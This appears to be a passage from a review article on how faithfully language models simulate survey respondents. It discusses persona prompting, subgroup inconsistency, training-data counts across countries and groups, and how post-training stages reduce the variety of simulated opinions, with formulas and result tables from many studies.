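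A researcher who needs simulated respondents must still turn percentages into individual answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) studied this step in *Probable but Not Valid*, using 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. They simulated 100 Lithuanian employees answering 68 questions about work. Averaging the probabilities came much closer to the real answer shares than rounding each simulated employee's expected score to a single answer.

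Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities restored most of the variety but weakened the correlations between questions, by more than half in seven models. Each draw is independent of the person's other answers, so a simulated employee may claim to be devoted to the job in one answer and bored by it in the next.

### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

Changing one line of a prompt can make a model's account of a country's politics look much better. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, November 2026) demonstrated this using real choices between pairs of policy proposals. The choices were made online by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, each of whom had made at least 20. For each choice, a model received the person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right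 scale, and had to choose between the two proposals, which were given in the original language.

The researchers first ran nine open models on the Chilean choices, each at three levels of randomness. The models picked the same proposal as the real person 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three of the models then answered for all three countries, with the proposals in both orders. Swapping the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the choices, even with randomness turned off.

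To measure variety, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted a statistical model that predicts choices from each person's and proposal's position on a two-dimensional map. They made separate maps from the human and simulated choices, aligned them using the proposals, and compared how widely the people were scattered. The variance of the simulated people was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. Their standard deviation was therefore roughly 0.06 to 0.32 times the human one. The simulated variance stayed below the human variance in all 270 further fits from different random starting points.

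The original prompt gave each person's political position as a number without indicating which end of the scale was left. When the researchers labeled the ends extreme left and extreme right for one model, Qwen3-32B, 28% of its choices changed in Chile, 21% in France and 22% in Brazil.

The labels made the model's political divisions more human-like. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia estimated how differently the left and the right valued each proposal, then correlated the model's differences with the human ones. With the proposals in their original order, the labels raised the correlation from −0.44 to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. The correlation also rose in all three countries with the order swapped.

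The negative correlation in Chile means the model tended to assign the left's preferences to the right and vice versa, as it might if it read the scale backwards. Someone who saw only the unlabelled version could easily have blamed a shortage of Chilean text in the training data.

Other errors remained even with the labels. The match with individual choices improved by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. In France and Brazil even this gain is doubtful, because the match improved with the proposals in one order and worsened in the other. The published files for those countries list each person's chosen proposal first, so a model that favours the first option looks accurate in the original order.

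The simulated responses did not reliably become more varied either. With the proposals in their original order, the simulated variance fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human variance in Chile, but rose to 28% in France and 19% in Brazil. Those increases did not occur when the proposals were swapped. The model still exaggerated the differences between left and right, by a factor of about 2.7 in Chile and 1.1 to 1.6 elsewhere.

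The short personas probably account for some of the missing variety. On a held-out set of Chilean choices, a simple rule based on each proposal's popularity was right 67.9% of the time, and adding people's social and demographic traits raised this only to 68.7%. These traits therefore explain little of the difference between people's choices, and rewording them cannot explain the rest. But the language models were right only 53% to 61% of the time on the same choices, which is worse than the popularity rule, even though that rule uses no information about the individual. The test of the labels is also limited because it used a single model, which the researchers chose after seeing the earlier results.

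### When subgroups don't add up to the group

In a real survey, women's answers are the weighted sum of the answers of Protestant women, Catholic women, atheist women and so on. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, call this structural consistency and test whether language models have it. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigration, using questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas ranged from no traits to a combination of sex, race, education and religion, which gave 395 subgroups. They then weighted the subgroups' answers by population share and combined them.

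When the personas had up to three traits, GPT-4's most likely answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose it, which was the answer about half of the real respondents gave. When the personas also included religion, the most likely answer for the combined population became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which only 23% of respondents chose. The largest Llama model made the same switch. A third of the real respondents were atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular", so adding religion shouldn't have made the population as a whole more conservative.

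The answers on immigration were more consistent, but largely because the models gave nearly every subgroup the same answer. GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of the probability on one option for almost every subgroup. Real respondents agreed that strongly in only 30% of subgroups, and even that figure is probably too high. The subgroups averaged about 16 respondents, and a group that small can be unanimous by chance.

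Li and colleagues suggest that models are uniform because training rewards them for matching the user's opinion. If a share pᵢ of people hold view i, and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This is highest when the model always gives the most common view. If people split 60/40, always giving the majority view matches 60% of the time, while answering in the true proportions matches only 52% of the time. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt.)

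The argument works for a reward that counts only matches, but not for ordinary next-word training, which uses a logarithmic penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. It therefore fits some kinds of post-training better than it fits a base model.

The method of reading the answers may also have contributed to both problems. Li and colleagues used GPT-4's token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues found to be far too confident. Suppose that mentioning religion lowers a persona's support for free choice from 55% to 45%. Overconfident probabilities could turn this small change into a switch from near-certain support to near-certain opposition, and many such switches would change the total. Asking the model for percentages instead would show how much of the inconsistency remains.

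Li and colleagues propose asking about many subgroups and combining the answers to get more variety. But this procedure produced the wrong majority on abortion. For women, it lowered GPT-4's expected rate of matching real answers from about 0.5 to 0.35.

### Prompting for a wider range of opinions

More detailed personas do not reliably produce more varied opinions. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to seven models. The prompts ranged from no persona, to a one-sentence occupation, to a biography of about 150 words. Yao split the replies into separate opinions and used numerical encodings of the text to measure how much they differed in meaning.

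A persona's occupation alone produced most of the gain in diversity on most models. Adding age, race, gender and location reduced diversity on three of them. Raising the randomness setting or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives did almost nothing. Adding different personas helped more. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, roughly three quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group appeared in no other. Interviews and group discussions also drew out largely different opinions, so combining them produced a wider range than either did alone.

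These results concern the range of opinions, not how many people hold each one. A simulation could include every view held in a town and still badly misestimate the share of residents who hold each view.

### Which errors a better prompt repairs

Changing the prompt can largely repair flattening in a population's totals. Chen and colleagues had four models simulate the same people answering the same questions with two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for the probability of each answer. They measured the distance from the real distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Asking for probabilities cut the divergence from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02 on the American questions, and from 0.23–0.38 to below 0.05 on the World Values Survey for three of the four models. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*,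 found a similar improvement in three model families. When the models simulated respondents separately, based on 2,414 real people, the answers concentrated on one option, while a single request for the whole distribution kept a realistic spread.

Asking for percentages gives worse results on some questions, however. Gong and colleagues found that where nearly all Americans agreed, the model's stated distributions were too spread out. Simulating individuals, who all gave the same answer, was more accurate. The method of asking can therefore change which subjects seem easy for a model to represent.

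Exaggeration is harder to fix by rewording the question. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for single answers, the share of variation explained by traits such as politics or country was typically 8 percentage points too high on the American survey and 11 on the World Values Survey. When they asked for probabilities instead, the excess was 10 points on both. The same change reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess on the World Values Survey from 14 points to 5, but it did not eliminate the excess for any model.

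Changing the answer format does not always correct a wrong average. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents answered numerical questions either with any number from 0 to 100 or with a multiple of ten. Allowing any number gave smoother, less clustered distributions, but both formats underestimated the average.

Meister and colleagues got better results by giving models a group's real response distributions on the five most similar questions. This worked better than a persona alone for every model except GPT-3.5. With only a persona, models estimated that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 33%. Adding the examples greatly reduced this error. But the method requires survey data about the group, which researchers are least likely to have for people who seldom answer surveys.

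## Correlational studies: does the amount of training data predict fidelity?

The data hypothesis is that models most accurately portray the people and subjects that appear most often in their training data. If so, they should do better on Canada than on Myanmar, and better on abortion than on dental insurance. Researchers can test this by counting how often places or subjects appear in a body of training text and comparing the counts with the models' errors, but few have done so.

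### Place names and the World Values Survey

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 small models that had the same design and were trained on web text from the same source, DCLM, but differed in size and in the amount of computation used to train them. They also tested 35 larger base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their opinion data were World Values Survey answers from 17 countries and territories, none of them in Western Europe or the United States. Each prompt gave a person's country, sex, age group, education, class, religiosity and whether they lived in a town, and the model assigned a probability to each answer.

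They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of people, and qᵢ the model's probability, for answer i. It is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. If people split 40/30/20/10, an even guess scores 0.11, and a prediction with the shares reversed, 10/20/30/40, scores 0.46. Among the 35 larger models, the lowest average error was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar, the best and worst results for any place.

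To measure data prevalence, Ziems and colleagues counted city names in a random sample of one billion tokens from DCLM. They used ten large cities for each place and left out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which both India and Pakistan have. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times and Myanmar's cities 761 times. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a quantity that is easy to mistake for fidelity.

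That quantity was how well a model's general ability predicts its fidelity. The team combined each model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills into a single number. For each place, they calculated how much of the variation in the models' errors this number explained. It explained 60% for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. So a more capable model is reliably better at portraying Canadians but not Pakistanis. The percentage tended to be higher for places with more mentions.

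This doesn't show that models make smaller errors about places with more text. General ability could explain most of the variation even in a country that every model portrays badly. Canada had more than twice as many mentions as India, but India had the lowest error. The correlation also compares regions rather than subjects, so it can't explain why a model might predict answers about religion better than those about health.

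The evidence is weak even for regions. The published counts cover only eight places, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.96. Counting city names is also a crude measure, because they appear in hotel listings and football results that contain nothing about what residents believe. Pakistan's cities had nearly five times as many mentions as Myanmar's, yet general ability explained slightly less of the variation in Pakistan than in Myanmar.

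The results may also depend on how ability is measured. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) scored 35 models on how often they agreed with the majority of people about everyday statements and how often they correctly predicted what most people would think. Within a model family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score 8.6 percentage points higher. But the scores did not correlate significantly with users' ratings of the models in head-to-head comparisons.

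### The forecast for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much computation would bring Myanmar's error close to zero. Among their 85 small models, the error for Myanmar fell by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in computation. The best larger model had an error of 0.48, so eliminating it would take 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, or a factor of 10^1.92 ≈ 83.

The straight line behind this calculation can't continue indefinitely, because a hundredfold increase in computation would give an error of −0.02, and this kind of error cannot be negative. Elsewhere the paper describes scaling as a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error and the error never reaches zero. If −0.25 is the exponent of such a law, 83 times the computation would still leave a third of the error, or about 0.16.

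The slope and the starting point also come from different models. The team measured the slope on small models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. One of the larger models, Yi 1.5 34B, learned from 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 7,000 times the top of the small models' range. If the error had kept falling by 0.25 per tenfold increase across that gap, it would already have fallen by almost 1. Either the small models' errors were very high, or the decline has already slowed.

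Ziems and colleagues note that an earlier forecast for a different model was accurate to within 0.2% after a 300-fold extrapolation, but they advise readers to treat their own figures as rough magnitudes.

Computation explained 90% of the variation in error for Myanmar among the small models, whereas general ability explained 8% among the larger ones. Training data may explain this difference. The small models were all trained on text from the same source, and those with more computation were generally trained on more of it, including more about Myanmar. The larger models come from developers who chose different text, and a model can improve at mathematics or programming without being trained on any more text about Myanmar.

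### Fidelity, wealth and document counts

Other studies examine fidelity itself but use wealth and internet access as stand-ins for the amount of text. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared models with World Values Survey answers from 59 countries and found closer matches in wealthier and more technologically advanced ones. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found a similar pattern for life satisfaction. Three models had larger errors in countries with lower development, income and internet access, even after the analysis accounted for people's individual characteristics.

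The relationship between training data and fidelity is fairly weak in the only study that reports its strength across many countries. People in 125 countries had estimated what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) asked four models to predict those estimates. Depending on the model, internet access explained 8% to 24% of the variation in errors, and GDP per person explained 11% to 27%.

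Even the part that wealth explains may not be due to training text, because surveys may also be less reliable in poorer countries, or their questions may translate less well. Powdthavee and Geiger also fitted ordinary regressions to national statistics, and these had about the same average error as the best language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (4.8 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively). The regressions used no web text, so if their errors are also larger in poorer countries, a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

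Jian and colleagues found that further training a model on text in a particular language improved its accuracy for the populations that speak it, though unevenly. This is stronger and more direct evidence for the data hypothesis than a correlation with wealth, because the same model changed after training on more text.

However, a model can be accurate about a country without being accurate about the individuals in it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two small models on 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. The models recovered almost none of the differences between individuals in the same country, although the pooled test could detect a correlation as small as 0.02. Many of these countries are wealthy and well documented, so a small model evidently doesn't learn how a country's inhabitants differ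 just from having plenty of text about the country.

Document counts predict what a model has learned about a culture's food and clothing. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures might eat or wear, then searched the training text for documents linking each item to the culture. The model seemed to have memorised more distinctive items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because it counts an item as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture.

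The model often filled gaps with items from better-documented cultures, for example by putting South Koreans in kimonos. If something similar happens with opinions, a model trained on little text about a country might give its people the views of a better-documented neighbour. But a question about dinner has many acceptable answers, while matching a survey requires reproducing a particular distribution of responses. A model could learn a country's dishes without learning what share of its people support the death penalty.

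### Text about a group and text by its members

Counting how often a group's name appears mixes what its members write with what other people write about them. A blind woman who posts about immigration may not mention that she is blind. If she doesn't, a model can learn about opinions on immigration from her post, but not which opinions blind people hold. The word "blind" is more likely to appear in text by a charity, a journalist or a relative.

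Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model prompted to answer as a member of a group may imitate what outsiders think the group is like. Online text rarely includes its author's identity, so a prompt that names a group draws on passages that name the group, and outsiders may have written many of these. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

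To test the argument, they asked some people to answer open-ended questions as themselves and others to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to. They then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers four models from 2023 resembled more. For a question about what it is like to belong to the group in America today, this gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

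Each group had 48 comparisons on political questions. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase it positively. The comparisons are not independent tests because the measures overlap, and the counts don't measure how large the differences were.

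The result for White people is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the data hypothesis. White Americans must have written a large share of the English text online, but they seldom mention being White. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that people of other races are more likely to mention their race. A group can therefore write a great deal and still give a model little evidence of what its members think, because the text rarely identifies them as members.

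They also replaced group labels with names, because people's names often appear alongside what they write. Asking a model to answer as "Darnell Pierre" usually produced answers closer to those of Black men than asking it to answer as "a Black man". Names also helped for Black women, with some exceptions, but helped less for White people. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers did not examine the models' training text. They also did not compare insiders with outsiders for any political party or religion.

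Training a model on text by a group's members does seem to improve fidelity, at least on single questions. It did when Williams and colleagues trained Phi-3 on members' Reddit posts.

### The hard case of American politics and religion

If the amount of text were decisive, models should be especially good at portraying America's political and religious groups. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the public training text of three model families, leaving out code and mathematics. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the text used to train base models, about 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, which is a large number in collections of this size. There were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.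 That gap is small compared with the one in Ziems and colleagues' sample, where Canadian cities had 36 times as many mentions as Myanmar's.

Models seem to have learned a lot about American politics as a subject, and Verasight found that simulated answers were better on politics than on new products. Yet SimBench's largest losses were for groups defined by religious practice and politics, though its choice of questions may have inflated them. In other studies, models exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans.

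Text about a group can mislead a model even when there is plenty of it. A Democrat writing about Republicans, or a journalist writing about either, tends to focus on how the parties differ. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* formalises this tendency as the share of one group that gives an answer divided by the share of the other group that does. If 10% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats hold some extreme view, the ratio is 5, which makes the view seem typically Republican even though 90% of Republicans do not hold it. More text of this kind would reinforce the exaggeration.

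*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) draws on surveys that measure people's mistakes about their political opponents by comparing how partisans answer a question with how the other party expects them to answer. If a model's portrayal of Republicans were closer to Democrats' expectations than to Republicans' own answers, that would extend Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's finding to political parties.

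But text by outsiders can't be the whole explanation, since partisans and believers also write a great deal about themselves and often say who they are. Those who do are probably more committed than the rest. If a model learned about Catholics only from posts that begin "As a Catholic", its training data would include little from those who go to Mass only at Christmas and rarely think about doctrine. So even text by a group's members can make the group look more devout, or more partisan, than it is.

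The political content of training text does predict the opinions that models express by default. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the positions in a model's training text and the positions the model expressed. But the training texts were so alike (0.96 on average) that we can't tell from these results whether a model's positions reflect its own training text or web text in general.

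A model's answers can also match its training text closely without matching public opinion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, studied 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they found relevant documents in public training text and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They compared these ratings with the answers of eight models and at least 1,500 Americans per case. The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with their own training text at 0.63 and 0.57, whereas most of the eight models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. But Xu and colleagues asked the models for their own views, not those of either party.

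### What a proper test would count

A proper test would begin with a model whose training text is public. For each combination of group and subject, such as evangelicals on immigration, researchers would count the documents about the subject, those that mention the group, and those that its members wrote. They would then compare the counts with the model's error in portraying the group. The comparison would have to hold constant how the model is questioned, how divided the group is, and how far its views differ from the public's.

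No published study appears to do all of this, though several do part of it.

| Study | Counted training text | Separated text by and about a group | Scored portrayals of people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziems and colleagues | By city name | No | Yes, but did not correlate the scores directly with the counts |
| Jian and colleagues | No, used national indicators | No | Yes |
| Li, Goel and colleagues | By culture | No | No, food and clothing |
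| Ceron and colleagues | By policy issue and position | No | No, default opinions |
| Xu and colleagues | By court case and position | No | No, default opinions |
| Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson | No | Indirectly, by comparing insiders with outsiders | Yes |

Researchers can already count training text by subject, using the scheme in *Organize the Web* (2025) for sorting web pages into topics, including politics and religion. Counting it by author is much harder. Researchers could search for phrases such as "as a Catholic mother", or assume that posts in a church's forum are by its members, but both methods would miss people who never state their religion.

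Even good counts would leave some doubt about cause, because much-discussed groups differ from obscure ones in other ways. To settle more, researchers could take two copies of the same text, replace posts by a group's members in one copy with an equal amount of other text, and train a small model on each. If the model trained without those posts portrayed the group less accurately, the missing text would be the likely reason. Ziems and colleagues' 85 models show that even small base models improve measurably on opinion surveys, so the experiment wouldn't require a model as large as the commercial ones.

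## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

A base model and the assistant built from it share nearly all their training text, so a shortage of text about a group can't by itself explain why one portrays the group better than the other. Several research teams have compared such pairs, and most report that post-training reduces the variety of models' answers. They disagree about whether it makes models better or worse at predicting opinion overall, largely because they questioned the models in different ways.

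### Why rewards concentrate answers

The logarithmic penalty used in text prediction forces a model to allow for every common answer. If 30% of the people who write about a question hold a certain view, giving that view a probability of 1% instead of 30% raises the model's penalty from 1.2 to 4.6 each time the view appears.

Training on rewards has no such safeguard. The model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training maximises:

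average reward − (1/β) × KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, p is the new one, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that maximises this quantity. In the notation used here, it is:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

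where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty instead, and so divide by it.) The proof is short. As *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sets out, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between the model's distribution and this one, so it is highest when the two are identical. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness.

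Suppose a base model gives two opposing views a probability of 50% each, and one earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other, perhaps because raters find it slightly more tactful. With β at 10, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(1), or 2.7, and the split becomes 73/27. With β at 50, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds by exp(5), or 148, and the split becomes 99.3/0.7. Without the penalty, the better-scoring view would reach 100%, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, whose effect the penalty only limits.

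The same reward moves a model further from people's views where people are more evenly divided, provided it doesn't favour the minority. Suppose a base model matches people exactly, β is 50, and the reward is 0.1 higher for one of two views. Where people split 95/5 and the reward favours the majority, the trained model gives the majority's view almost every time, and its total variation distance from people is 0.05. Where they split 50/50, the distance is 0.49. If the reward favoured the 5% instead, the majority's view would fall from 95% to 11% of the model's answers, a distance of 0.84.

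When two views earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their odds unchanged. It doesn't describe supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of most post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage again uses the logarithmic penalty, so the model learns the proportions in its examples, but these typically show the answers of one helpful assistant rather than those of a population.

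### Matched pairs on economic opinion

Grief-Albert and colleagues gave three matched pairs of open models 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about the economy, each with four possible answers. The models portrayed the American public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's real answers. Giving all four answers equal probability scored 0.271.

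| Model | Base, emulation | Post-trained, emulation | Base, estimation | Post-trained, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

All three base models were better at emulation than their post-trained versions, but the post-trained versions were better at estimation in the two larger pairs. The base models' emulations were still not especially good. They beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which suggests that their misplaced answers usually fell close to the right ones.

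The post-trained models gave more repetitive answers than the base models. When the post-trained models emulated the public, the researchers told them to reflect "the full range of American opinion" and set the randomness high. Even so, across all the tests, the overlap in two-word phrases between their answers was 8 to 14 times that of the base models. The two kinds of model needed different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

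Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distance between each pair of groups in the survey and in the models' emulations. The base models' distances were about 70% as large as those in the survey, while the post-trained models' were roughly twice as large. The base models ranked the distances more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

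Concentration alone could produce the doubling. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a tax, and a model always gives each group's majority view, the difference grows from 15 points to 100. Grief-Albert and colleagues also consider another explanation, that a post-trained model plays an assistant who plays the survey respondent, so every group's answers are filtered through the same character. Their data can't distinguish this from a simple loss of randomness.

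### Gains on consensus, losses on division

Hu and colleagues tested whether the effect of post-training depends on how divided people are. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions (ones that post-training has taught to follow instructions) on SimBench questions sorted by human entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers are spread. Where people nearly all agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which corresponds to a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question.

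The correlation describes averages over many questions, and individual questions vary far more. Hu and colleagues' regression on single questions explains only 17% of the variation in error. In that regression, the base models' total variation distance falls by 0.25 from questions on which people completely agree to those on which they are completely divided, while the instruction-tuned models' distance rises by 0.10.

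The fall in base models' error as people become more divided is weak evidence that these models understand disagreement. An even guess misses a 95/5 split by 0.45 but a 55/45 split by only 0.05, so any model that hedges will seem to improve as disagreement grows. The best ordinary base model also scored only 15.9 out of 100. The rise in error for instruction-tuned models is more informative, because hedging would have made their error fall.

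Instruction tuning still raised the score by 4.7 points on average over all the questions. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide this effect into two parts. They estimated that tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 and that, with tuning held constant, the score rose by 15.6 points per unit of entropy, so the reduced variety lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The rest of tuning's effect was a gain of 6.5 points, which they attribute to models following instructions better.

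Those 6.5 points also include the effect of a change in method, because Hu and colleagues used next-word probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models. When they used next-word probabilities for instruction-tuned models too, the scores were much lower, often far below the score of an even guess. A model that learned only to write usable percentages during tuning could therefore appear to have become much better at representing human disagreement.

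Meister and colleagues found that models do better when they state percentages, and the advantage can be large. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, 2025) had five leading models portray groups from three surveys. On OpinionQA's score, expressed out of 100, the models averaged 81 when they stated percentages and 64 when the researchers counted five separate answers. Five answers can't show a distribution in any detail, which exaggerates the gap. But when the researchers fitted a simple correction to real survey data and applied it to new questions, the averages rose to 86 for percentages and 85 for separate answers, so the separate answers must have been wrong in a fairly regular way.

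This difference in method largely reconciles SimBench's results with those of Grief-Albert and colleagues. Reading next-word probabilities is a shortcut for emulation, so SimBench in effect compares base models' emulation with post-trained models' estimation. In the same comparison in the table above, the post-trained model does better in the two larger pairs (0.213 against 0.263, and 0.185 against 0.274) and the base model does better in the smallest pair (0.248 against 0.285). Similarly, in SimBench, instruction tuning helps models with more than about 10 billion parameters and often harms smaller ones. When both versions emulate, the base model does better in all three pairs.

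Neither study tests whether the entropy result would hold if researchers questioned both kinds of model in the same way. Grief-Albert and colleagues' figures for separate groups hint that it would. Democrats and very liberal people were the least divided groups, since an even guess was furthest from their answers. The two larger post-trained models emulated these groups best, whereas their base versions did not. However, a liberal lean acquired in post-training would produce the same result.

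### The stage at which variety disappears

Most of the loss can occur at the first stage of post-training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the three stages that turn it into Tulu 3, an openly documented assistant. At each stage, the model answered as real respondents to the World Values Survey, in 10,000 combinations of a person and a question, drawn from twelve countries and six questions. Each persona described the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values in about 60 words.

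The table separates Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States from Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Stage | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio, all countries | The five Western countries | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After imitating example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
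| After learning from preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The spread ratio fell from 1.22 to 0.59 at the first stage of post-training, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The later stages changed little. The base model's answers varied more than people's, and some of that variation was noise, because its average error on the answer scale was larger than the later versions'. But its response distributions were closer to people's than those of any other model in the study, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with about 0.7 for the three later versions.

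Ziaei then trained the preference-stage model further on real answers to 15 other questions from the same survey, rewarding each respondent's own answer over one that somebody else gave. Accuracy rose to 57.9%, the highest in the study, but the spread ratio fell to 0.50. The ratio ranged from 0.87 in Britain to 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria, where the model kept only 11% of the spread in people's answers. Yet the model was right more often about Nigerians (60.9%) than about Americans (53.1%), so Nigeria would have looked like one of its better countries on accuracy alone.

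This method unavoidably loses some spread. Each simulated person gave the single most probable answer, so answers could vary only with the persona. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guess from the persona alone would have a spread ratio of about 0.31, both in Nigeria and on average. A ratio of 0.11 is well below that, so the model's answers missed some of the differences described in its prompts. Adding randomness by sampling from the model's full probabilities changed only 3.7% of its answers and raised the overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

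The gap between the two sets of countries opened during post-training. Ziaei suspects that models are trained on less text about the non-Western countries, but did not measure this. If a shortage of text caused the gap, it evidently didn't reduce the base model's spread of answers, and took effect only when post-training pushed the model toward one answer. The gap isn't universal. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller Chinese model, it was at most 0.08 before and after most kinds of survey training.

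Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which a model loses diversity depends on its training examples. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, had each write 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. A version that learned to reason from examples written by two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at the imitation stage and almost none afterwards. A version trained on examples from more sources lost 38% of the base model's diversity at that stage and another 23% of it when learning from preferences. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

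Other versions were trained on rewards directly from the base model, without either of those stages. They kept 93% of the diversity on average, although no penalty held them near the base model. Most of the rewards were for correct mathematics, working code and following instructions, so they did little to favor one opinion over another. Equal rewards leave the odds between opinions unchanged, so this result need not contradict the account of rewards above. Imitating a narrow set of examples may therefore have done more than rewards to concentrate the opinions of these open models.

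OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the same family, also scored lower on SimBench after the imitation stage in all three sizes. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 13.8 to −20.5, then recovered to 9.4 after learning from preferences. Imitation may not have caused all of the fall, because the measurement method also changed to stated percentages at that stage. The method stayed the same during the recovery.

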